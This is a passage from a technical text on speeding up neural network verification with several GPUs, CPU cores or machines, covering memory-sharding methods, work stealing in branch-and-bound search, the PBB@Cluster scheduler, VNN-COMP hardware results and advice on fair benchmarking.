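A GPU needs the neuron ranges before it can choose the slopes, but computing them by bound propagation would require further exchanges between the GPUs and use up part of the memory saved. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore use interval arithmetic inside the divided layers, which takes less computation but ignores how values depend on each other. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. If the next layer adds these, the result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic uses only the ranges of y₁ and y₂, −2 to 2 each, and gives −4 to 4.

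The error grows quickly with depth:

| MNIST network | Pairs of divided layers | Largest change in a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256x2 | 1 | 0.00000006 |
| 256x4 | 2 | 5.64 |
| 256x6 | 3 | 792 |

All these bounds are valid, but one that is 792 too low is unlikely to prove anything. Tensor parallelism is practical here only for shallow networks.

### Dividing the stored weights

The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix. Just before computing a layer, the GPUs exchange halves so that each has the complete matrix, and afterwards they discard the half they received. Every GPU therefore performs the same operations as a single GPU would. In all eight correctness tests, the bounds were identical to the single-GPU bounds to the last bit.

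To estimate the memory saved, Vorobyov and Ilyushin consider a network with d layers of width h. Let C be the number of coefficient matrices in memory at the same time. One GPU needs memory for about (d + C)h² numbers, while each of P GPUs needs memory for about

(d/P + 1 + C)h².

The 1 stands for the matrix that the GPUs have just assembled. With four layers and C = 2, one GPU stores 6h² numbers, while two GPUs store 5h² each, or 17 percent less. With eight GPUs, each would store 42 percent less. The saving can't exceed half, however many GPUs are used, because every GPU keeps all the coefficients.

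The measured savings on two GPUs were larger:

| Network | Peak on one GPU | Peak on each of two | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 neurons | 3,800 MB | 2,527 MB | 34% |
| 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB | 34% |
| 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB | 39% |

Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference to memory that their formula omits, such as space the single-GPU version loses to fragmentation. The savings were negligible for layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer.

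These figures come from bounding a query once. During branch-and-bound, the optimized slopes use most of the memory, and every GPU holds a full set of them. On the MNIST network 256x6, adding the second GPU raised the peak on each card by about 4 MB, because the exchange needs some space. On a medium-sized CIFAR-100 ResNet, the peak fell from 960 to 930 MB. On a larger ResNet, it rose from 4,611 to 4,642 MB, although the verifier proved that property before splitting.

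The second GPU doesn't speed up the search either, because each GPU runs the whole branch-and-bound round itself. The 27-fold advantage in an early test (see the section on batching) came from unequal workloads.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin say the next step is to divide the slopes among GPUs. Each subproblem in a batch has its own slopes, so assigning subproblems to different GPUs also divides the slopes. This saves memory only when the batch is large. It would not have helped with the larger ResNet, where memory use peaked before the first split.

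### Dividing the tree

In domain-parallel search, every GPU holds the whole network and bounds different subproblems of the same query. One way to organize it is as follows:

1. One GPU runs the ordinary batched search until it has at least one full batch for every GPU.
2. It sorts the open subproblems by their bounds and deals them out in turn, so that each GPU gets a similar mix of easy and hard ones.
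3. Each GPU runs the batched loop on its own pool.
4. A GPU whose pool is about to drop below a full batch takes subproblems from the GPU with the longest pool.
5. The run ends when all the pools are empty and no subproblems are in transit, or when a GPU finds a counterexample.

Unlike a thread in classical work stealing, a GPU should request more work before it runs out, because a nearly empty batch takes almost as long to process as a much fuller one. On the Base image network, copying a batch takes milliseconds and bounding it takes about a second, so if the GPU sends its request when it starts its last full batch, the new subproblems arrive long before that batch is finished.

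Whole batches are a natural unit of transfer between GPUs. Suppose each batch holds 1,024 subproblems, and one GPU's pool has 12,000 subproblems while another's has 1,000. Moving half the difference, or 5,500 subproblems, would balance the pools exactly. Moving five whole batches comes close, leaving 6,880 and 6,120. A GPU with fewer than two full batches cannot give one away without leaving its own next batch partly empty.

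Pools of equal size can still require different amounts of work, so the GPUs may have to rebalance again. But each transfer moves thousands of subproblems, so they can correct the imbalance with few messages.

The benefit of extra GPUs depends on the number of open subproblems. The table compares the time needed to split every open subproblem once, ignoring communication. It reuses the illustrative times from the batching section, where a round takes 20 milliseconds plus 0.01 milliseconds per subproblem and a batch holds at most 4,096 subproblems.

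| Open subproblems | One GPU | Four GPUs | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 ms | 20 ms | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 30 ms | 23 ms | 1.3 |
| 4,096 | 61 ms | 30 ms | 2.0 |
| 16,384 | 244 ms | 61 ms | 4.0 |

Four GPUs are four times faster than one only when there are enough open subproblems to fill a batch on each. With 1,000 open subproblems, most of the added capacity goes unused.

### Dividing every round equally

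A simpler design keeps a single pool and divides each batch between the GPUs. *An Adaptative Multi-GPU based Branch-and-Bound* (Chakroun and Melab, 2012) tested this on a scheduling problem with two Nvidia Tesla T10 GPUs. In each round, the CPU selected thousands of subproblems and gave half to each GPU. It then waited for both GPUs, merged the bounds and discarded the subproblems it could rule out.

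On the largest problems, one GPU was 78 times as fast as a single CPU core and two GPUs were 105 times as fast, so adding the second GPU made the search only 1.35 times as fast. If the second GPU halved the bounding time, about 49 percent of the single-GPU running time stayed fixed, and even an unlimited number of GPUs could not have made the search much more than twice as fast as it was on one. Selecting, splitting and discarding subproblems on the CPU probably account for much of this fixed time, along with the copying.

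A verifier would lose less, because it spends nearly all its time on bounding and gives every child the same number of gradient steps, so GPUs of the same model would finish their halves at about the same time. The single pool also makes rebalancing unnecessary. However, every round must wait for the exchange, which matters more for small networks with rounds of a few milliseconds than for larger ones with rounds of a second.

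No published verifier appears to move ReLU subproblems between GPUs or machines during a search. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that others have studied domain-parallel search, but they cite no example. They list a version with input splits as future work.

### CoVerD and its fixed division

Two verifiers for few-pixel attacks use several GPUs on one query. In such an attack, an adversary may change up to t pixels of an image to any value. With t = 4, an MNIST image has about 15.6 billion sets of four pixels to consider. CoVerD, introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), checks larger sets called blocks, chosen so that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one of them. If no change to the pixels of any single block can alter the classification, the network is robust to the attack on that image. When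 CoVerD cannot prove this for a block, it replaces the block with smaller ones that cover the same sets of t pixels.

Large blocks reduce the number of checks but fail more often. CoVerD therefore bounds a sample of blocks of each size before the search and estimates the total time from their success rates. In one run with t = 4, the choice included these two options:

| Number of blocks | Average size | Success rate at that size | Estimated time |
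|---|---|---|---|
| 292,561 | 34 pixels | 94% | 21.2 minutes |
| 137,561 | 41 pixels | 66% | 27.9 minutes |

CoVerD chose the larger number of blocks, and the search took 23.5 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. The search consisted of a very large number of similar pieces, so the estimate from sampling was close.

CoVerD divides the work between GPUs statically. It numbers the blocks, and with eight GPUs, each GPU takes every eighth block. A formula generates each block from its number, so the GPUs don't need messages to get their work. Each GPU also refines its own failed blocks. Generating blocks this way also saves memory. For one covering with t = 5, storing the larger design from which CoVerD derives its blocks would have taken 124 GB.

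Static division works better here than in the earlier example with eight subtrees, because each GPU gets about 36,600 blocks and the differences between blocks mostly average out. The run made 659,326 bounding calls, which would take 22.2 minutes per GPU at 16.2 milliseconds each, the average for sampled blocks of 34 pixels. This is 95 percent of the actual search time, so little of that time can have been spent waiting.

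### Four GPUs and batching in FocusBranch

*FocusBranch* allows a more direct estimate of the speedup. It tests CoVerD+top-t-GP, a later version of CoVerD that has tighter bounds and cannot bound blocks in batches, on four Nvidia H100 GPUs and again on one. In the single-GPU run, all other parallel workers were also reduced to one.

On two combinations of network and attack size, the tool verified the same number of images with one GPU as with four. For 19 images on a small MNIST network, the mean time fell from 124.7 seconds with one GPU to 33.1 with four. For two images on a convolutional network for clothing pictures, it fell from 1,246.6 seconds to 328.5. Both speedups are about 3.8, an efficiency of about 95 percent. The paper doesn't confirm that both runs verified the same images, but the matching ratios suggest that they did.

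FocusBranch also bounds many subproblems together on each of its four GPUs. On convolutional networks, it nearly always starts with the same kind of blocks as CoVerD+top-t-GP, so comparing the two shows the effect of batching. FocusBranch was 1.1 times as fast as CoVerD+top-t-GP with one GPU and no batching, and 11.5 times as fast when both programs had four GPUs and FocusBranch also used batches. Batching therefore made FocusBranch roughly ten times faster, a considerably larger gain than the additional GPUs gave.

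FocusBranch also splits on which pixels the attacker changes, mainly for fully connected networks. Each of these subproblems specifies a few pixels, and each of its children adds one more. The subproblem for pixels 1, 3 and 7 has three possible parents: {1, 3}, {1, 7} and {3, 7}. If the verifier has proved any of these safe, it can drop the child without bounding it.

To use this rule fully, FocusBranch needs the results for every subproblem on the parents' level, whichever GPU computed them, so it completes one level before starting the next. GPUs may have to wait for each other at the end of a level, but an attack on six pixels has only six levels of such splits. In a ReLU tree, by contrast, each subproblem has a single parent, so GPUs can work at different depths without losing any opportunity to prune.

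### PBB@Cluster: two levels of load balancing

*Solving large permutation flow-shop scheduling problems on GPU-accelerated supercomputers* (Gmys, 2020) describes PBB@Cluster, a program that moves work both within GPUs and between them. It searches for the order of jobs that finishes the last job as early as possible, when the jobs pass through a row of machines and every machine must process them in the same order. A subproblem fixes some jobs at the start of the order and some at the end. The program uses ordinary branch-and-bound with an incumbent.

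It stores work as ranges of whole numbers. With four jobs, there are 24 possible orders, which it numbers from 0 to 23. Each choice for the first split covers six of them:

| Child of the root | Orders |
|---|---|
| First | 0 to 5 |
| Second | 6 to 11 |
| Third | 12 to 17 |
| Fourth | 18 to 23 |

The next split divides each group of six into three groups of two, and the last split divides those into single orders. A depth-first search works through the numbers from left to right. When it rules out the third child, for example, it skips to 18.

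A worker's remaining work can be described by two numbers, the first and last orders in its range. Suppose a worker has orders 4 to 23 left and an idle worker steals from it. The thief takes the right half of the range, orders 14 to 23, and the victim keeps 4 to 13. Since 14 = 2 × 6 + 1 × 2, the thief can find its starting point by going to the root's third child and then to that child's second child, without a list of subproblems from the victim. The program can rule out large parts of a range at once, so the half with more orders left may contain less work, and workers have to steal repeatedly.

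#### Stealing inside the GPU

Each GPU runs 16,384 independent depth-first searches, which Gmys calls explorers. A group of 32 threads runs each explorer. The explorers work in step, each selecting a subproblem, bounding its children and discarding the hopeless ones. An explorer with an empty range is idle until it gets more work.

The GPU starts a stealing phase only when fewer than 80 percent of the explorers are active, leaving some idle until then to avoid the overhead of stealing. To match thieves with victims in parallel, it numbers the 4⁷ = 16,384 explorers with seven digits in base 4. Two explorers are neighbors if their numbers differ in one digit, so each has 21 neighbors. Every empty explorer checks its neighbors one after another and takes the right half of a range if no other thief has claimed it, and if the range is longer than average and contains at least 8! = 40,320 orders.

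On an Nvidia V100, one step of all the explorers took between 0.3 and 1.1 milliseconds, depending on the size of the problem. Load balancing, data transfer and other overhead accounted for 14 to 28 percent of the running time.

The explorers search depth-first because storing all open subproblems would be impossible. For the largest problem that PBB@Cluster solved, Gmys estimates that a breadth-first search would need 1.4 petabytes.

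#### A coordinator that works from copies

A coordinator process keeps a copy of the ranges assigned to each GPU. A GPU contacts the coordinator when it runs out of work, when it finds a better solution, after enough successful steals between its own explorers, and at least every 30 seconds. A separate CPU thread handles the messages so the GPU can continue searching.

Suppose the coordinator has recorded that GPU A is searching orders 100 to 999. A has since reached order 300 but has not yet reported this. When GPU B runs out of work, the coordinator halves the range it has recorded for A. It gives 550 to 999 to B and records 100 to 549 for A. At its next contact, A reports that it still has 300 to 999. The coordinator keeps only the orders in both ranges, 300 to 549, and sends this range back to A.

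This lets the coordinator reply to B immediately, without interrupting A. However, A may search some of B's orders before the change reaches it. That wastes time but can't make the answer wrong, since no order is left out.

In practice, a GPU has thousands of ranges. The coordinator chooses the GPU with the most remaining orders, selects as many of its ranges as the idle GPU can accept, and transfers the right half of each. A single transfer can therefore supply all 16,384 explorers. For problems with 100 jobs, this many ranges takes up about 2.1 MB.

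The coordinator also saves all the ranges to disk at regular intervals. With 256 GPUs, the file is about 500 MB. After a crash or the end of a supercomputer job, the program reads the file and continues from there.

#### Results on up to 384 GPUs

Gmys measured speedup on three scheduling problems on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. The program received the optimal solution at the start, so it only had to prove that no better one existed. This makes the runs similar to verification proofs, in that the threshold was fixed and the tree's size did not depend on the number of GPUs.

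| Problem | Nodes | Time on one GPU | Efficiency of at least 90% | Efficiency at twice that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 122 billion | 54 minutes | up to 16 GPUs | 84% on 32 |
| Medium | 564 billion | 4 h 22 min | up to 32 GPUs | 89% on 64 |
| Large | 3,660 billion | 27 h 23 min | up to 64 GPUs | 89% on 128 |

With more GPUs than the last column shows, efficiency dropped sharply because the coordinator was busy nearly all the time. It spent longer converting the very large numbers in the messages than sending or receiving them. On 384 GPUs, the large problem took about seven and a half minutes, 215 times faster than on one GPU, but efficiency fell to 56 percent.

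Larger problems can make use of more GPUs because the number of transfers between GPUs grows much more slowly than the search tree. Two searches on seven GPUs needed roughly the same number of transfers, although one took less than 8 seconds and the other about 15 minutes. GPUs were idle mostly at the beginning, before the program had found the difficult parts of the tree, and at the end, when little work remained.

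The largest completed proof covered 339 trillion nodes in 13 hours and 17 minutes on 256 GPUs. Gmys estimates that a single CPU core would have needed 64 years.

More hardware explains only part of PBB@Cluster's improvement over earlier programs. In 2006, another group solved a problem called Ta056 in 25 days, using 328 processors on average. PBB@Cluster solved it in 170 seconds on 128 GPUs. It visited about 270 billion nodes instead of 175 billion because it used a weaker bound, but that bound was much faster to compute. An earlier program with the same bound had solved Ta056 in 33 hours on a single 16-core machine. Replacing linear programming with bound propagation in verifiers similarly gave weaker bounds that were faster to compute.

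### What a verifier could take from PBB@Cluster

#### Numbering a ReLU tree

A verifier could number its tree in a similar way. The whole query would be the range from 0 to 1, its first half would be the range from 0 to 1/2, and so on. But a range refers to the same part of the query on every GPU only if all the GPUs make the same splits.

The scheduling program meets this condition even though it chooses some of its splits during the search. At each node, it fixes the next job at either the start or the end of the order. Both options give the same number of children, so the numbering stays the same. The choice depends only on the bounds of those children, which any GPU can recompute exactly.

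A verifier often chooses which neuron to split on using optimized slopes, which can vary with their starting values, the number of gradient steps and rounding. Suppose two GPUs each take half of a query without being sent a list of splits, so each chooses its own. The first splits on neuron 7 and searches the half where it is active, while the second splits on neuron 9 and searches the half where it is inactive. If both GPUs verify their halves, the verifier reports a proof, but it would miss any counterexample for which neuron 7 is inactive and neuron 9 is active, because neither GPU has checked those inputs.

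The GPUs should therefore send the splits themselves or, with input splits, the reduced input box. Any GPU can continue from the box without the splits that produced it.

#### Replacing ranges with split lists

The coordinator can still reassign work from its own copy. Suppose GPU A last reported 4,000 open subproblems, and GPU B has none left. The coordinator immediately gives B 2,000 of A's subproblems. When A next makes contact, the coordinator tells it to drop those 2,000 and all their descendants. A can identify a descendant by checking that the descendant's split list contains every split of a reassigned subproblem. This check serves the same purpose as comparing two ranges.

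The coordinator can divide a range at any point, but it can't divide a single subproblem without choosing a neuron to split on. It can only reassign subproblems that A has reported. If A's last report contained just one large subproblem, B has to wait for A to split it and report again.

The copy also goes out of date quickly. With one-second rounds and a batch of 1,024, A can split about 30,000 subproblems in the 30 seconds that PBB@Cluster allows between contacts. Few of the 4,000 reported subproblems might still be open, and A would have spent much of that time on subtrees that now belong to B. Verifiers would need to report more often, perhaps every few rounds. At 240 bytes per split list, a report of 4,000 subproblems is about 1 MB, which is small enough to send that often.

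#### Leaving out the stealing inside the GPU

PBB@Cluster has to balance thousands of separate searches inside each GPU because it cannot store one shared pool of subproblems. Most verification trees are small enough to fit in a shared pool, so a verifier usually has no separate searches to balance. A query with billions of subproblems might eventually require depth-first search, but each search would then also have to store or recompute the slopes and neuron ranges for the subproblems on its path.

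#### The cost of a node

In the scaling tests, one GPU processed about 37 million scheduling nodes per second, or one every 27 nanoseconds. A verifier takes far longer per subproblem. The fastest ACAS Xu run described earlier took 3.5 microseconds per subproblem, about 130 times as long. On the Base image network, Beta-CROWN took 0.57 milliseconds with the faster of its two scoring rules, about 21,000 times as long. The GPUs differed, but that explains only a small part of these gaps.

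When nodes take longer to process, GPUs contact the coordinator less often. If a GPU running a verifier with one-second rounds needs new work after about as many rounds as one running PBB@Cluster, it would contact the coordinator about a thousand times less often. A coordinator that saturates at 128 GPUs in the scheduling tests could then serve many more.

The amount of work in a verification query would usually cap the number of GPUs at a lower figure. In the last column of the results table, the small problem had about 100 seconds of single-GPU work for each of its 32 GPUs, and the other two had more. An average Base query took Beta-CROWN 118 seconds on one GPU with the faster rule, which at 100 seconds per GPU is enough work for only one.

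## One GPU with large batches compared with many machines

A GPU, many CPU cores or several machines can speed up a verifier. The best choice depends mostly on how many subproblems a query needs and how many of them are open at once.

### A model of the running time

A simple formula covers all these options:

T = nc / (we) + r

Here n is the number of subproblems, c is the average time a worker takes per subproblem, w is the number of workers, and e is their parallel efficiency once they all have work. The last term, r, is the time for the first bound and the ramp-up. For a single GPU, w is 1 and c is the time for a full round divided by the number of children in it.

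To find how many CPU cores match one GPU, set the two running times equal and ignore r:

cores = (n × c on one core) / (n × c on the GPU × e).

If the GPU and the machines use the same bounding method and splitting rule, n is about the same for both and cancels out. Wang and colleagues ran Beta-CROWN on the Base image network using one CPU core and using a GPU. Their averages work out to 31.6 milliseconds per branch on the core and 0.57 on the GPU. Matching the GPU would take 56 cores at perfect efficiency, or 70 at 80 percent efficiency.

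When the bounding methods differ, the number of branches, n, has to stay in the formula. On the easy Base queries of Xu and colleagues, none of which timed out, the LP-based BaBSR took 0.89 seconds per branch and their GPU verifier took 4.6 milliseconds, a ratio of 195. But BaBSR needed only 585 branches per query, compared with 2,589 for the GPU verifier, so 44 cores running BaBSR at perfect efficiency would have matched the GPU.

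### A wide tree and a narrow tree

The next example uses round numbers based on the Base network and leaves out the time for the first bound. A GPU round takes 70 milliseconds plus 1.1 milliseconds for each subproblem it splits, and a batch holds 1,024 subproblems. A CPU core takes 63 milliseconds per split. On the wide tree, many cores work at 80 percent efficiency and four GPUs at 90 percent.

The 70 milliseconds is an estimate from Xu and colleagues' unbatched GPU runs, which took about 73 milliseconds per split on the easy Base queries if they needed as many splits as the batched runs.

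The wide tree has 100,000 splits and soon fills every batch. The narrow tree has 2,000 splits in 200 levels, with only ten open subproblems at each level.

| Hardware | Wide tree | Narrow tree |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 6,300 s | 126 s |
| 64 cores | 123 s | 13 s |
| 1,000 cores | 8.5 s | 13 s |
| One GPU | 117 s | 16 s |
| Four GPUs | 33 s | 15 s |

On the wide tree, the single GPU takes 1.8 seconds to ramp up and then 1.17 milliseconds per split. It finishes in about the same time as 64 cores. Adding machines of either kind helps a great deal.

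On the narrow tree, ten cores are as fast as a thousand because the other cores have no work. The GPU spends 70 of the 81 milliseconds in each round on fixed overhead, so even ten cores are faster. Adding three more GPUs saves less than two seconds.

The 80 percent efficiency is realistic for a few dozen cores, since nnenum's threads spent about 90 percent of their time on the search with 48 cores. It is optimistic for 1,000 cores, because the AWS Lambda runs gained little beyond about a hundred workers. PBB@Cluster was at least 90 percent efficient on up to 64 GPUs, but only on its largest problem.

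A GPU can still be much faster on a narrow tree if each subproblem involves enough arithmetic. On the Deep network, where queries need few splits, Wang and colleagues report average times of 5.7 seconds on the GPU and 47 seconds on one core. Computing the first bound alone involves thousands of neurons, which can be enough work to keep a GPU busy.

### A larger batch or a second GPU

A larger batch spreads the fixed cost of a round over more subproblems. If a round takes a milliseconds plus b for each subproblem, doubling a batch of size B gives a speedup of

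(a/B + b) / (a/(2B) + b).

A second GPU gives a speedup of 2e, so it beats the larger batch when e is more than half of this value. With a = 70 and b = 1.1, as above:

| Current batch size | Speedup from doubling it | Efficiency at which a second GPU is equally fast |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.67 | 83% |
| 64 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 256 | 1.11 | 56% |
| 1,024 | 1.03 | 52% |

A larger batch and a second GPU both need enough open subproblems to fill the added capacity. The larger batch needs no new hardware, so it is worth trying first if the current batch is small and memory allows it. At a batch size of 1,024, increasing it further is almost useless, and a second GPU is clearly better. For a large network, memory may already limit the batch to a few subproblems, so a second GPU is the only one of the two options available.

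### How much of the early speedup came from the GPU

In 2020, Xu and colleagues reported that GPU bound propagation was about 10 times faster than the best LP-based verifier on the Base network, 4 times faster on Wide and 20 times faster on Deep. They used a GTX 1080 Ti and one core of an Intel i7-7700K. The LP-based verifiers also had only one core, because they could not use more effectively. An LP-based search on eight cores at 80 percent efficiency would have been 6.4 times faster than on one core, enough to overtake the GPU on Wide.

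In 2021, Wang and colleagues claimed that Beta-CROWN, using an RTX 3090 and one CPU core, was up to three orders of magnitude faster than LP-based search. The average times show smaller speedups over BaBSR, with Beta-CROWN 20 times faster on Base, 37 times on Wide and 483 times on Deep. These averages understate the speedup because 36 to 49 percent of BaBSR's queries hit the one-hour limit.

Both results are now mainly of historical interest, but the 2021 paper also includes runs without a GPU. These make it possible to separate the effect of the hardware from that of the method:

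| Network | BaBSR | Beta-CROWN, one core | Beta-CROWN, GPU | Gain before adding the GPU | Further gain from the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,368 s | 249 s | 118 s | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Wide | 2,871 s | 178 s | 78 s | 16 | 2.3 |
| Deep | 2,751 s | 47 s | 5.7 s | 58 | 8.3 |

The gain before adding the GPU comes mostly from replacing linear programs with bound propagation. Some of it also comes from a better splitting rule, which on the GPU made Base queries 1.9 times faster but Deep queries only 1.08 times faster. The BaBSR times come from its developers, so differences between computers also affect the gain.

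Timeouts obscure much of the GPU's speedup on Base and Wide. On Base, four of the 100 queries timed out on one core and three on the GPU. If each timeout counts as 3,600 seconds, the remaining queries took an average of 110 seconds on the core and 10.5 on the GPU, a ratio of about 10. The same calculation for Wide gives 35 and 6.4 seconds, a ratio of 5.5.

Using 16 cores instead of one reduced Beta-CROWN's average time on Base by only 11 percent, to 223 seconds. Wang and colleagues suspect that a limitation in PyTorch kept the speedup small. Xu and colleagues also saw a less than proportional speedup with up to eight cores sharing the arithmetic of each matrix product. Neither experiment shows what would happen if each core searched its own subtree.

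A GPU does not make up for a slow method. SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, also runs on a GPU. In a test on 100 images for each of two networks, SDP-FO took 178 minutes per bound on average, while Beta-CROWN took 3 minutes and got tighter bounds.

### What the competition shows

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, lets each team choose one of three Amazon cloud machines that cost about the same:

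| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None |

At these prices, an A10G costs about as much as 32 virtual CPUs. A virtual CPU is normally one of two threads on a core, so the GPU has to be at least as fast as about 16 cores to justify its price. By the estimates above, it easily is on a wide tree.

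*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools. Four of them used the g5 machine, including the top two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. PyRAT came third on the 64-CPU machine, ahead of two GPU tools.

In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the g5 machine, according to Ladner and colleagues. PyRAT was now one of them and came third again. Its unchanged rank does not show how much the GPU helped, because both PyRAT and its competitors had changed.

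The three tools on the CPU machine finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. The ninth, SuperSimple, makes no splits at all. The twelfth, SobolBox, mainly looks for counterexamples by sampling, and its claims that a property holds are not proofs. Only nnenum, in eleventh place, is a complete verifier. Its results varied widely:

| Benchmark | Queries | Solved by nnenum | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
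| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 183 | 186 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 1,080 | 841 | 1,080 |
| MetaRoom (indoor images) | 100 | 52 | 99 |
| CORA (small images) | 180 | 22 | 152 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 194 | 22 | 194 |

The CPU tool does best when few inputs can change. ACAS Xu has five inputs and LinearizeNN has four. The aircraft-parts networks have hundreds of inputs, but only 2 to 16 of them can change in a robustness query.

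On ACAS Xu, nnenum proved all 139 properties that hold. It took 0.99 seconds on one, where α,β-CROWN took 2.37 seconds, and 61.5 seconds on another, where α,β-CROWN took 2.26 seconds. Both tools got full points on both properties because they finished within the 116-second limit.

The overall scores are a poor measure of how hardware affects performance, because penalties can erase most of a verifier's points. nnenum solved 78 percent of the safeNLP queries and earned 8,410 points, but 54 penalties of 150 points each reduced its score to 310. A GPU also does not guarantee good results. On the lsnc_relu benchmark, which concerns the stability of neural controllers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 queries, while PyRAT found eight counterexamples and proved no properties.

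### Why few teams would build a cluster verifier for it

The competition gives each tool only one machine, so a team could not use a verifier written for many machines. The scoring also gives little reward for speed, since an answer after one second earns no more points than an answer after 100 seconds if both meet the time limit.

In the regular track, the time limits for the 3,373 queries add up to 132.2 hours, an average of 141 seconds per query. The winner solved 3,164 of the queries, so a cluster could have improved its result only on the other 209.

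Providing clusters would also be expensive. If all 13 tools had used the full time on every query in both tracks, the competition would have needed about 1,900 machine-hours, or about 31,000 with 16 machines per tool. Ladner and colleagues already mention the high cost of the cloud machines, and have published the evaluation platform so that teams can test on their own servers.

Programming effort may be a smaller obstacle. In two months, two developers used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck, which came second and includes its own GPU branch-and-bound solver.

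### One query per machine

The simplest way to use a cluster is to run a separate query on each machine. The verifier needs no changes, and the machines exchange no subproblems. If there are many more queries than machines, this is usually the fastest way to finish them all, because it avoids the overhead of dividing a search tree among machines.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition comes from this kind of workload. Its developer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries for six image networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and 2,994 timed out. The timeouts alone took 832 machine-hours, which is 35 days on one machine or 8.3 hours on 100.

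Splitting a query is better when someone is waiting for a single answer or when only a few hard queries remain. For example, Wang and colleagues ran 100 Base queries on a GPU. The 97 solved queries took about 1,020 seconds in total, and each of the other three ran for its full hour. Four GPUs running one query each could finish the set in an hour, but those three would still be unsolved. If all four then worked on one hard query at a time at 90 percent efficiency, each hour would provide 3.6 GPU-hours of search. A good plan is therefore to run the queries separately first and then split any that remain unsolved.

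#### Ordering queries of unknown length

A central queue works well here because each task is a whole query and the master has little to do. If every query has a time limit L, all machines finish within L of one another, because a machine runs out of work only when the queue is empty, and each of the others is then on its last query. For the 60,000 queries on 100 machines, the wait at the end is at most 17 minutes, after more than eight hours of work, so the order of the queries hardly matters.

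When each machine has only a few queries, it is better to start the longest ones first. Running times are not known in advance, but a short first pass can identify the long queries. Beta-CROWN solved over 90 percent of the queries on Base, Wide and Deep within ten seconds, so the scheduler can give every query ten seconds, then immediately run the unsolved ones with longer limits.

If successive passes have time limits of 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds, a query that reaches the last pass has already used 110 seconds on failed attempts, which adds 11 percent to a full 1,000-second run. Saving the open subproblems between passes would avoid this loss.

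#### Several queries on one machine

When each core of a large CPU machine runs its own query, the runs compete for memory bandwidth and cache. Suppose 16 single-threaded runs of an LP solver such as Gurobi share a machine, and each takes 30 percent longer than it would alone. Together they do as much work as 12.3 separate machines with one run each. In 100 seconds, each run does the work it would do in 77 seconds alone, so some queries reach a 100-second limit that would otherwise have finished.

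Queries about the same network use the same weights, so a GPU could process their subproblems in one batch. For example, 100 queries with trees like the narrow one above would take 16 seconds each if run one at a time. Run together, they would supply 1,000 subproblems per round and all finish in 234 seconds, an average of 2.3 seconds per query. The verifier would need extra memory for each query's neuron ranges.

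Running many queries in one process also saves startup time. In the competition, nnenum's smallest startup overhead was 0.9 seconds and α,β-CROWN's was 5.6 seconds. At 5.6 seconds per query, startup for the 1,080 safeNLP queries would take 1.7 hours. The competition restarts each tool for every query and allows for the overhead in the time limits. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode as an idea for future years, which might reward tools that combine queries.

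### Comparing fairly

Comparing one GPU with many cores requires a common budget. VNN-COMP uses rental cost, but energy is another option and can give a different ranking. Suppose that, on the wide tree, the GPU machine draws 500 watts for 117 seconds and the 64-core machine draws 350 watts for 123 seconds. The GPU machine is slightly faster but uses about 16 watt-hours, compared with about 12 for the 64-core machine. The measurement should cover the whole machine, including any CPU cores that sit idle beside the GPU.

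Both sides should also run the same queries with the same time limits and stopping rules, and each should be able to use all the hardware counted for it in the comparison. Unequal workloads produced the spurious 27-fold advantage described earlier. To measure the effect of hardware alone, both sides also need to use the same bounding method and splitting rule.

The main result should be the time to an answer rather than the number of subproblems per second. On Base, Beta-CROWN processed 56 times as many branches per second on the GPU as on one core, but it was only about 10 times faster on the queries it solved, and its average time over all queries was 2.1 times better. The three queries that timed out took up 91 percent of the GPU's total time, so the branch rate mostly reflects searches that never produced an answer. A useful report gives the number of queries each setup solved and the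 times on those that both solved.

Proofs and counterexamples need separate figures because proofs depend much more on tree search. SuperSimple first looks for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property with bound propagation on the whole query. In the 2026 regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27 percent as many. A benchmark of mostly false properties would make tree search, and any hardware for it, look almost unnecessary.

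Counterexamples also need a common check, since a CPU and a GPU can round the same calculation differently. In 2026, the organizers checked every counterexample by rerunning the network on a CPU with fixed software versions. The input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output missed its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.
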